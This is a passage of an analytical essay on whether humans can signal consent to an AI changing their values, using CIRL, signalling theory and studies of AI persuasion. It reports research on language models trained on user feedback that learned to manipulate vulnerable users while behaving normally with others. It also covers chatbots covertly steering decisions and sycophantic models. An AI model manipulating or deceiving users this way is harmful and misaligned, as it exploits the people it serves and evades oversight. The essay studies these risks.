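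Even so, a sincere report can be a poor guide. Mindermann and Armstrong give reasons why a robot can't simply adopt people's own assessment of their rationality. People's judgements of their own values vary with the order of the questions. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after the experimenters argued for one of them. A person might sincerely press KEEP because of the last thing they heard.

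The robot might try to check sincerity by looking at how the person reached the decision, an approach Mindermann and Armstrong explore with a poker hand. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he is ahead. She would call in either case, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which reward she has, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain are not labelled.

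### Agreeing on a meaning

The simplest source for the assumption is an agreement. CIRL already relies on one, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of policies as the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ. If the players have agreed that KEEP means "serve θ", then it does. The paper leaves open what happens when several pairs of policies are equally good, as with the two buttons, where swapping their meanings gives a pair that works just as well. It also acknowledges that programming a real person to follow an agreed policy may not be feasible.

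Two players can sometimes come to share a meaning for an action without agreeing on it first. In Lazarski and Fisac's example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block, and then the robot places the last.

Suppose the human puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human is simply building will treat this as mild evidence for the first shape, because someone building the second would put a block there only half the time. If the robot initially gave the first shape a 20 per cent probability, it raises that to 33 per cent and puts its own block on top, and a human who wanted the first shape cannot prevent this.

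The outcome improves if each player thinks about the other. A human who wants the second shape sees that a side block might mislead the robot and puts the block on top instead, which works just as well because the order doesn't matter. A robot that expects this can be certain that a side block means the first shape.

But this reasoning needs some initial evidence to build on. The side block was already mild evidence before anyone tried to signal with it. In s₀, by contrast, every first action is equally good for every θ, so a robot that assumes the human is simply maximising reward learns nothing from either button. The human therefore gains nothing by choosing between them, and further rounds of mutual reasoning have nothing to amplify. The first block in Lazarski and Fisac's game is uninformative for the same reason. Because Armstrong stipulates that the first moves are equally good, choosing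 one has no natural meaning, and any meaning has to come from outside the game.

People usually supply the missing information through language. Economists call messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff "cheap talk", and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such messages work. In one example, Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. She and her employer, Rayco, both want her to have a demanding job if it is high and an undemanding one if it is low, so she can just tell Rayco which it is. She could equally say "swordfish" for high and "sauerkraut" for low, provided Rayco knows the code.

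There is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, so she has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin think this would be absurd between people who share a language. People start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, the words printed on the buttons matter a good deal, even though the mathematics of the game would allow any others.

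It is less obvious that KEEP holds up when we ask about motive. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it regardless of her ability, "my ability is high" is not self-signalling, and Rayco can learn nothing from it. More generally, Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk* that talk can reveal everything when the two sides have the same interests and is worthless when their interests are exactly opposed.

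The human and robot in CIRL share a reward, but whether this puts them in the favourable position depends on which reward they share. If engineers build a robot to serve whichever values the person ranks higher, it has the same interest as the person in understanding the press. A robot that maximises the compound reward, θ″, could understand KEEP perfectly and still take a′ and make 90 paperclips, because 90 is more than 54. Talk is credible here only if someone has already designed the robot to act on the ranking.

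### People who aren't signalling

Some people will press a button without meaning anything by it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal robot, which assumes that people are just pursuing their goals, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they are teaching. Either assumption can be wrong. They prove that in any game with shared payoffs, a pedagogic robot paired with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot paired with a person who is teaching.

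They also tried both robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. In the teaching half of the experiment, participants knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's points would add to their own bonus. The robots had to infer which colours were safe. The literal robot did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of them.

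Suppose that 70 per cent of people likewise choose a button deliberately and the rest press one at random. A press of KEEP then justifies 81.5 per cent confidence in θ, and the robot should make 50 of each. A robot that assumes everyone chooses deliberately will be 95 per cent confident in θ and make 90 staples.

Milli and Dragan suggest that the literal robot may be the safer choice. That advice doesn't help in s₀, where a literal robot learns nothing from the press. Lazarski and Fisac reject the advice for a different reason. They argue that a robot that treats people's actions as deliberate cues gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is inaccurate. But their results come from calculations about idealised players, while Milli and Dragan's come partly from real people, so Milli and Dragan's results should count for more on how people would use a button.

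### Paying to be believed

Charging for a press can deter people who would press idly. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard model. Workers in one group each produce 1 and workers in another each produce 2, but an employer can't tell them apart. An amount y of education costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second y/2, and it makes neither more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers gain by buying that much education.

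This is a separating equilibrium, in which different kinds of people act differently and so reveal which kind they are. In a pooling equilibrium they all act alike and the employer learns nothing, just as in babbling. Spence's groups separate only because education costs one more than the other. If it cost both the same, they would make the same choice.

With KEEP, the price can be the same for everybody because the benefits differ. Under θ, 90 staples are worth 18 more than 90 paperclips, so someone who wants θ served would pay up to 18 to get the staples. Someone who presses idly would pay nothing, and someone who wants θ′ served wouldn't press KEEP even if it were free. A low price is therefore enough to tell them apart. Similarly, in Spence's market, every y* between 1 and 2 sorts the workers equally well, and a higher y* only costs the productive workers more.

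Requiring people to give something up for their choice means dropping Armstrong's stipulation that nothing in s₀ affects anyone's reward. We would also have to decide what they give up. A staple is worth 0.6 to someone with θ = 0.4 and nothing to someone with θ′ = 1, so giving up staples reveals nothing about a person who already holds θ′. The smoker's packet is a real sacrifice because the smoker will miss it at ten o'clock.

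A payment is still behaviour, and the contrary human would pay as readily as the sincere one. To learn from it, the robot must assume that people don't pay for things they don't want. Most of us would accept that more readily than the assumption that people always mean what they say. But unwilling addicts pay for their drug every day, and the ranking would have added the most information in their case.

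Spence's employers also find out how productive people are after hiring them, so a mistaken belief about what education shows doesn't last. But the robot in CIRL never observes the reward, so if it misreads KEEP at the start, no later score will correct the mistake. The human won't complain after a′ either, because by then they want the paperclips.

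## Must the person know that manipulation is possible?

The smoker hands over the packet because they know what two drinks will do to them. Without that knowledge they would have little reason to hand it over, and doing so would mean something else. The calculation with the two buttons avoided this problem by assuming that the human knew exactly what the robot could do.

Armstrong asks only that the human be aware that the robot might manipulate them. For KEEP to mean "serve θ", this awareness must include three things. The person must know that something like a′ exists, since otherwise pressing KEEP isn't a choice about their values. They also need a rough idea of what a′ would do to those values. Someone who knows only that the robot "can change people" can't rank θ against θ′, because θ′ might be a life without cravings or a passion for paperclips. Finally, they must know that the robot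 will treat this particular press as evidence about which values to serve. Otherwise they might press KEEP for an unrelated reason, such as mistaking it for a light switch.

None of this requires the person to be able to resist. A smoker who foresees at eight that they will crave a cigarette at ten still wants one at ten, and brain surgery works even on patients who know what it will do. According to The Transmitter, Fogg and Nass showed some thirty years ago that flattery from a computer works even on people who know that the machine is flattering them. In Armstrong's proposal, knowledge matters because it makes the earlier choice informative. Fogg and Nass's participants, for example, could have asked beforehand that nobody treat their later good opinion of the computer as a considered judgement.

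### When only some people know

To bring ignorance into the calculation, remove the CHANGE button, so that a person either presses KEEP or does nothing. Let w be the probability that the person is aware. Aware people act as before, pressing KEEP with probability 0.95 if they want θ served and 0.05 if they want θ′ served. Unaware people press it 10 per cent of the time whichever they would want, perhaps out of curiosity. Then

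P(KEEP, if the person wants θ served) = 0.95w + 0.1(1 − w)

P(KEEP, if the person wants θ′ served) = 0.05w + 0.1(1 − w).

If one person in five is aware, these probabilities are 0.27 and 0.09. KEEP is only 3 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, instead of 19 times, so a robot that starts at even odds and sees KEEP becomes 75 per cent confident in θ. If the person does nothing, its confidence falls only from 50 to 44.5 per cent.

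| Probability that the person is aware (w) | Likelihood ratio of KEEP | Confidence in θ after KEEP | Confidence in θ after silence | Average information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| 0.8 | 13 | 92.9% | 19% | 0.44 bits |
| 0.5 | 7 | 87.5% | 33.9% | 0.19 bits |
| 0.2 | 3 | 75% | 44.5% | 0.04 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The information the robot gains falls much faster than w does. If a fifth of people are aware, the robot learns about a seventeenth of what it would learn if everyone were, because it can't tell which presses come from people who understood the button. In the office-supply game, the robot makes only staples once the odds in favour of θ reach 12.5 to 1. From even odds, a single press raises them that far only if w is at least 0.78. At w = 0.2, the robot responds to KEEP by making 50 of each.

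Silence is the bigger worry, because when few people know that manipulation is possible, most do nothing. A robot that wrongly assumes everyone knows will treat their silence as consent. At w = 0.2, it will be 95 per cent confident that a silent person wants θ′ served, when it should be only 55.5 per cent confident.

At even odds this mistake doesn't change what the robot makes, since it would make paperclips anyway. But suppose it starts out 95 per cent confident that it should serve θ, and so plans to make 90 staples. If it interprets silence correctly, its confidence drops only to 93.8 per cent and it still makes the staples, which are worth 54 to a person with θ = 0.4. If it assumes that everyone is aware, its confidence drops to 50 per cent and it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 36 to that person. Among people who want θ served, 73 per cent stay silent, and each of them loses 18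 for not objecting to manipulation they didn't know was possible.

Underestimating how many people are aware does less harm here than overestimating. If everyone is aware and the robot assumes that only a fifth are, it ignores some real consent and loses 3.4 on average. If only a fifth are aware and it assumes that everyone is, it loses 8.4. These figures depend on the example and on comparing θ and θ′ on their original scales, but a robot that is unsure about w has some reason to guess low.

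The robot has to get its estimate from somewhere, and this creates a hazard. Gorman and Armstrong warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* that an AI that learns people's irrationalities can also exploit them. If the robot learns who is unaware of a′, it also learns whom it could manipulate without objection.

An average can also mislead the robot. The talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* describes language models that researchers trained to get positive feedback from users. The models learned to manipulate the most vulnerable users while behaving normally with everyone else. If those users are also the least likely to suspect anything, a figure for the general public will be too high for the people at risk. Suppose w is 0.8 for the public and 0.2 for these users. If one of them stays silent, the robot's confidence in θ will be 19 per cent when it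 should be 44.5 per cent.

### Who buys the gym contract?

People can also fail to foresee changes in their preferences that nobody else causes, and economists have modelled this for decades. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example. Joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the resulting benefit has a value of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, so something t steps in the future counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Before joining, they value the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home, so they join. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

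Skalse and Abate cite a 1955 paper by Strotz for the proof that every kind of discounting can produce such reversals except exponential discounting, where each step of delay shrinks value by the same factor. They also show that for people who discount in any other way, behaviour alone doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy.

A naive person expects to keep wanting what they want now. They join the gym, go home and are 1 worse off. A sophisticated person predicts the reversal and doesn't join. If the gym offers a contract that charges members 2 for going home without exercising, the sophisticated person will sign. Going home would then leave them 2 worse off and exercising only 1, so they expect to exercise, and the plan is again worth 1 to them at the outset. They would pay up to 1 for this contract, while the naive person would pay nothing because they already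 expect to exercise.

So only people who foresee the change have a reason to bind themselves. Someone who turns down the contract may be content to go home, or may want to exercise and wrongly expect that they will. Silence in the game with one button is ambiguous in the same way.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled both kinds of person in a program that infers preferences. In their example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop from a distance, but the doughnuts are tempting up close. Alice takes the shortest path to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and ends up going inside. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

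Alice and Beth differ in one line of the program. When planning, Alice imagines her later self discounting the doughnut and the café as she does now, from a distance, while Beth imagines her later self discounting them from right outside the shop. The program isn't told in advance which kind of person it is observing, or whether the person discounts at all. It assigns each possibility a starting probability, then updates these probabilities together with its estimates of what the person likes.

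This lets the program infer preferences that a simple count of choices would miss. In one test it was given three trips by the same person, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café trip. It put the probability that the person preferred the café at 59 per cent. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a random error. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent thought that the person preferred the café, so the people were about as unsure as the program.

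People's explanations depended heavily on context. Another group of 120 people, who had first watched two trips that suggested a liking for the café, rated resisting or giving in to temptation as the best explanations of the two routes. People who hadn't seen any earlier trips, and who didn't know whether the walker knew the area, more often suggested a false belief (perhaps Beth had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed) or a plain preference.

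A robot could use the same method to estimate w from a person's conduct instead of assuming it. Someone who takes detours around doughnut shops probably also understands what KEEP is for. But this requires evidence from several occasions, and the human in s₀ acts only once. People also have years of practice with their own appetites but may never have encountered anything like a′, so someone who is sophisticated about doughnuts can still be naive about recommendation systems.

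Evans and colleagues also chose to treat the person's undiscounted values as their preferences, which makes giving in to the doughnut a mistake. This is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, and most people will accept it in the doughnut case.

Foresight can also make people harder to read. If the long route is closed, Beth may go straight to the nearest doughnut shop because she expects to give in anyway. To an observer, she will appear to want doughnuts even more than Alice does. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) models an agent who learns about the attributes of the available options and later chooses between them. In between, the weight the agent gives to one attribute may be multiplied by c, with probability p. A naive agent ignores this possibility, but a sophisticated one refuses to learn anything about that attribute if √p × (c − 1) is at least 1, as when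 there is a one-in-four chance that the weight will triple. This refusal looks like a lack of interest in the attribute, but the agent is trying to avoid caring about it too much. With a button made for the purpose, people who are aware of the manipulation at least don't have to protect themselves in ways that a robot will misread.

### Do people notice?

Several experiments have measured whether people notice an AI influencing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had secretly set to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for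 society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided.

Few of them noticed the slant. Among participants who shared the assistant's opinion, 10 per cent disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those it contradicted. Yet only about 20 per cent of those it contradicted thought it had affected their argument, compared with 34 per cent of those who shared its opinion. People who shared its opinion also accepted more of its suggestions, which may explain this difference.

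A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, published in March 2026, used more recent models and more contested subjects, such as the death penalty and felons' right to vote. Its two experiments had 1,485 and 1,097 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Attitudes moved towards the assistant's side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among the roughly 30 per cent of people in the first experiment who accepted none of its words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant still called its suggestions reasonable and balanced (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

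The assistants in these experiments were biased but had no plan for influencing people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with a hidden aim. In their study, 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions, about purchases or personal conflicts, with one of three chatbots. One tried to help, another had secret instructions to steer the person towards a harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of established psychological tactics. In the personal conflicts, about 42 per cent of decisions shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 13 per cent with the helpful one. For purchases, the figure was around 60 per cent with the manipulative chatbots and either 28 or 36 per cent with the helpful one (the paper gives both numbers).

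Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful. In their feedback on the purchases, 13 per cent of those who had talked to the plain manipulator mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 per cent of those whose chatbot also had the tactics. For the personal conflicts, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives, so some participants may have had suspicions they didn't mention. The tactics didn't make the chatbot any better at changing people's decisions, so the plain manipulator did as much harm while arousing less suspicion about purchases.

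Flattery can make a system seem more trustworthy. The Transmitter describes a study, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants frequently called the flattering models "objective" or "fair".

Using any of these percentages as w would be a mistake, because they measure whether people noticed a particular influence while it was happening or soon afterwards. The awareness condition is about what people know beforehand, and someone can know that chatbots may be slanted and still miss the slant in the one they are using. The smoker needs to have learned that the craving comes, which they did from mornings when they regretted the night before, but they don't need to notice the moment it starts. A person who never catches an AI changing their mind has no such experience to learn from, so they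 will have to find out from somebody else that this can happen.

### What warnings do

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's attitudes shifted less than those of people who weren't told. The researchers had expected the advance warning to help, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

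This result is bad news for anyone who hopes that informed people can protect themselves, but it does less damage to Armstrong's idea. The people warned in advance were aware and changed their minds anyway, as the smoker will, yet if they had been offered a KEEP button before they started, their answer could have been perfectly informative. The experiment measured whether their attitudes changed, not whether they wanted them to. The group that learned of the bias afterwards matters for the timing of the choice. Once a person's values have changed, they judge any news of the manipulation by their new values, so the choice has to come first. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he at least knows the "seed" of the idea is his. This gives him a record that later influence can't alter, so he doesn't have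 to rely on being able to resist it.

Warnings protect people in some settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had participants pretend to be doctors and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI gave advice, which was always wrong for samples with a 60/40 mix of dark and light cells. In one experiment, half of the 198 participants saw a notice that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. On the samples where the AI was wrong, people who saw the notice made errors 15 to 19 per cent of the time, depending on the type of error the AI made, compared with 24 to 35 per cent for the others. The difference persisted after the researchers switched the AI off. In a further experiment, though, people with the AI and the notice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

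The notice didn't make people reject good advice. On samples with a 40/60 mix, which were just as hard to judge, the AI was right, and warned and unwarned people made about the same number of errors. This is probably because participants could check the advice by looking at the cells. People writing about the death penalty have nothing comparable to look at, and someone wondering whether they really prefer paperclips has even less to go on.

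Where people can't easily check, a warning may only make them more suspicious. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held a view about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, tried to talk them out of it. Some participants had first read that the model's training data favoured sources on the other political side.

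Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party, it fell by 0.86, or 28 per cent less. People who were warned wrote more and argued more. A milder notice, which said that AI models can be biased but that companies try to correct this, had significantly less effect than the partisan warnings. The effect therefore depended on what the warning said as well as on whether people received one.

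Here the warning made people more resistant, as opponents of manipulation would want, but the claims they resisted were true. Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34 per cent of those given no warning abandoned it entirely, compared with 22 per cent of those given the strongest warning. The warning also influenced their beliefs, arguably in a worse way than the conversation did.

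DiGiuseppe and Robison also asked whether people would use AI again to challenge their opinions. Those who had read the strongest warning were a fifth of a standard deviation less willing. This is the result in these experiments that comes closest to a protective choice, since people who had learned about a possible influence said they wanted less of it in future. But they were only answering a survey question, and the warning had pushed them towards that answer.

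### Explaining without steering

If people need to know about a′ to choose well, someone has to tell them, and the robot probably understands a′ best. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Armstrong considers whether an AI could inform people without manipulating them. He once expected that one could specify manipulation separately from human values, but he came to doubt it.

His argument starts with a well-meaning AI that wants to explain something important to a person less intelligent than itself. It will simplify, leave out details, emphasise what helps and play down what would confuse. A skilled manipulator does the same. Requiring the AI to be truthful doesn't separate explanation from manipulation, because the choice and order of true statements can mislead.

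In the office game, the robot could truthfully tell the human that after a′ they will value its best batch at 90 instead of 54. It could also truthfully tell them that after a′ they will no longer care at all about the thing they now like most. Someone who hears only the first statement may well leave KEEP alone, while someone who hears only the second will probably press it.

Armstrong thinks the only real difference between explanation and manipulation is whether the person understands the situation better at the end. Understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for producing it has an incentive to bring about a particular state of mind, which is also what a manipulator wants. He doesn't consider the problem hopeless, because extreme manipulation is recognisably different from explanation, even if there may be no boundary between the two, and designers can forbid some practices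 outright. An AI whose values are close to ours would also have less reason to manipulate us.

One commenter on the post suggested testing a person's understanding by whether they can make correct predictions. This test would suit the awareness condition well. The smoker can say at eight what they will ask for at ten. A person deciding about a′ could likewise say what they would do afterwards, and the robot could check the answer because it can predict the compound policy. The same commenter thought it would be harder to catch a subtler kind of manipulation, in which an AI draws a person's attention to some of their motives and away from others. That person could still predict their own behaviour perfectly, even though the robot had decided which of their motives guided the choice.

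Even honest information can change what people value. In a related discussion, another participant observed that people who come to understand more tend to become more individualist and respect traditional practices less. He welcomed these changes but accepted that people with different values could object to them. If a long briefing has such an effect, the person who presses KEEP no longer has quite the θ they started with, and the briefing was itself a mild a′.

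A short notice, written in advance by someone other than the robot and worded the same for everybody, leaves much less room for steering. But it also gives people only a vague idea of θ′, so more of them will choose wrongly. Suppose the notice makes everyone aware but raises the rate of wrong choices from 5 to 20 per cent. The robot then learns 0.28 bits on average from what a person does. If a thorough briefing keeps the error rate at 5 per cent but reaches only half of the people, the robot learns 0.19 bits, so on these figures it does better with the vague notice.

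## How much must the person be able to communicate?

A person who knows about a′ must still be able to communicate their answer. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong requires "enough bandwidth" for this but doesn't specify how much. In his example, the robot has one manipulative action, so if it already knows θ and θ′, the person only has to pick one of the two, which takes a single bit.

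A real robot could influence a person in many ways, and the person might welcome some of them. They may want the robot to persuade them to exercise but not to join a political party. One bit can't express that, so the person needs to send something more like a list.

### Twenty kinds of influence

A choice among n actions carries at most log₂(n) bits, which is 1 bit for two actions, about 2.32 for five and 10 for 1,024. It reaches this maximum only if the robot assigned every action the same probability beforehand and the person never picks the wrong one by mistake.

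Suppose there are 20 kinds of influence, such as flattery, reminders and leaving out awkward facts, and the person accepts some and rejects the rest. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible lists of accepted kinds, so communicating one that follows no pattern takes 20 bits. If the person communicates by pressing one of five buttons at a time, eight presses can distinguish only 390,625 lists, so the person needs at least nine presses.

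Mistakes increase the number of answers needed. If 5 per cent of a person's yes-or-no answers are wrong, each answer carries 0.71 bits, just as a press of KEEP did, and 20 bits take about 28 answers, assuming very efficient questions. A robot that asks about each kind once has a 36 per cent chance of getting the whole list right. If it asks about each kind three times and goes with the majority, it needs 60 answers and has an 86 per cent chance. Repetition helps only with random slips, since a person who misunderstands what "flattery" covers will give the same wrong answer three times.

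The person needs to communicate much less if the list follows a pattern. If the robot can order the 20 kinds from mildest to most drastic, and knows that the person accepts everything up to some point, only 21 lists are possible. Five error-free answers are enough to identify the right one if each question roughly halves the lists that remain. A robot that started with the mildest kind and worked upwards could need 20 answers. Prior knowledge also reduces the robot's uncertainty about the list, to only 9.4 bits if it knows that people reject any given kind nine times out of ten.

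The person also never has to communicate more than the robot can use. In the office-supply game, specifying θ exactly could take any number of bits, but telling the robot which of its three batches to make takes only 1.58 bits. The human's first move also has three options, so it can convey exactly that much information.

*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) gives an example of how much a known pattern in a person's preferences can reduce the number of questions they must answer. A person who expects to be tempted later may want to limit the menu they will choose from. Twenty items make about a million possible menus, and ranking them all without a known pattern would take some 19 million yes-or-no answers. Milli assumes a particular economic theory of temptation and gives an algorithm whose number of comparisons grows as n² log n, where n is the number of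 items, or as n log n if an approximate ranking is enough. Going from 20 items to 40 squares the number of menus but multiplies the comparisons by only about 5, or 2.5 for the approximate version. This reduction depends on the theory, so the algorithm will produce the wrong ranking for a person who doesn't fit it.

The list also gets longer if the person's verdicts depend on the situation. A person might accept flattery when they have asked for encouragement but reject it when the robot is selling something. If every verdict depends on three yes-or-no facts about the situation, each kind of influence needs eight verdicts, and the list grows from 20 bits to 160.

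An influence that nobody foresaw is harder to deal with. A twenty-first kind of influence adds only one bit, but nobody can ask about it until somebody has thought of it. A similar problem arises if a′ would give the person values that no one has held before. People have had cravings for a long time, so there is a short word for them, but if θ′ has no name, the robot must first describe it, and the person then depends on that description.

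A general rule such as "nothing that works only if I don't notice it" is short and also covers the twenty-first kind, but the robot has to apply it as the person meant it. The person can send fewer bits because the robot already has an understanding, right or wrong, of what counts as noticing.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second. For example, a fast typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of a thing within a few seconds and the other tries to guess it. If the guesser usually wins, the first player must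 be choosing from about 2²⁰ things, which amounts to about 20 bits.

The figure is rough. Zheng and Meister's table lists 4.9 bits per second for memorising binary digits, about 39 for speech, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the case "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). The conscious rate applies here because the person is supposed to send the message deliberately.

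At 10 bits per second, the list of 20 verdicts takes two seconds and the 160-bit version takes 16. An hour is enough for 36,000 verdicts. The phrase "no secret persuasion" has 20 characters, so it carries about 20 bits, and a fast typist can produce it in two seconds. If a single action in Armstrong's game can be a typed sentence, one action can carry plenty of information.

Slow communication rarely prevents people from saying which influences they accept, but it does prevent them from supervising a fast robot case by case. If a robot devised a hundred new influences every second, nobody could approve or reject each one, so people would have to rely on rules.

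The estimate also doesn't measure how long it takes to decide what to say, because the typist is copying somebody else's words. Zheng and Meister's tasks all have some standard for a correct answer, which they use to separate information from noise, but there is no such standard for which values a person should want to keep. A low rate also doesn't limit how much an influence can change someone. Zheng and Meister discuss kittens that grew up among vertical stripes, which reorganised part of the kittens' visual cortex even though, by their calculation, the kittens had acquired only about 2 bits.

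### A push or the off switch

People also tell robots what they want without typing anything, for instance by pushing them aside, demonstrating a task or switching them off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices from a set of options. The robot needs to know C, the set the person was choosing from, and ψ, which maps each option to something the robot would do. Switching the robot off maps to stopping where it is, and leaving it on maps to carrying on. The robot then assumes that the person picks option c with probability

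P(c | θ, C) = exp(β·R(ψ(c); θ)) / Σₓ exp(β·R(ψ(x); θ)).

The sum covers every option x in C. The formula is the exponential rule again, with β as its multiplier, except that R now scores a whole course of action. When an option, such as the instruction "avoid the rug", fits many courses of action, the robot uses their average score.

Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot that has to reach a goal without touching lava. In a similar case, suppose the robot gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses either 5 or 15 for each square of lava it crosses, and that it considers both penalties equally likely. Its current route crosses three squares of lava. If the person switches it off and β is 0.2, its confidence in the higher penalty rises only to 58 per cent, because the route is worse than stopping under either penalty.

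Now suppose the person could also have pushed the robot onto a route that crosses one square. That route is worth 5 at the lower penalty and −5 at the higher one. If the person still chooses the off switch, the robot learns more from that choice than it would have if a push had not been possible. Its confidence in the higher penalty rises to 75 per cent, because at the lower penalty the person would probably have pushed it instead.

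Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a "meta-choice". In their simulations, a robot that took it into account learned more than one that considered only the feedback. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that assumed they had picked it for a reason drew badly wrong conclusions. They advise dropping the assumption for people who make this choice poorly, but they didn't test how well real people make it.

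In a meta-choice, the person has the same reward function throughout and chooses how to tell the robot about it, so the choice doesn't express a meta-preference, despite its name. One could add KEEP and CHANGE to C as options, but the formula would still score both by R(·; θ), so an unwilling addict's wish for different values would look like a mistake.

The formula helps explain why awareness matters so much. Jeon and colleagues say a major concern is that the robot may be wrong about C. A robot that interprets silence as consent makes this mistake, because it assumes KEEP was among the options the person was considering.

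The same approach lets a robot work out which question would teach it the most, but a robot that picks the questions can also steer the answers. In simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were most useful at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two routes became more useful later for fine-tuning.

### Training the person instead

When people's answers don't fit the robot's assumptions, designers usually change the assumptions, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change the answers instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically say which of two examples of an AI's behaviour they prefer, and the system infers a reward function from their choices.

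In these experiments, participants first learned the scoring system of a driving game and then compared pairs of short routes. An algorithm can assume that people judge a route by the points scored along it or by how good the driver's decisions were. The two rules give different answers when, for example, a van collects coins while driving away from a valuable destination. The researchers tried to get people to use one rule or the other by displaying the relevant numbers, training them in the rule, or just rewording the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the first rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the second.

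| Change | Rule | Choices that fit the rule without the change | Choices that fit it with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Points scored | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displaying the numbers | Quality of decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points scored | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Quality of decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, choosing in another | Points scored | 60.0% | 86.3% |
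| Training in one game, choosing in another | Quality of decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Points scored | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked well, but it requires knowing the reward function in advance, so it cannot be used to discover one. That experiment had about 40 people in each group, while the others had only 9 or 10, each comparing about 50 pairs. In another experiment, where the game involved chance, rewording the question produced no significant shift towards the intended rule.

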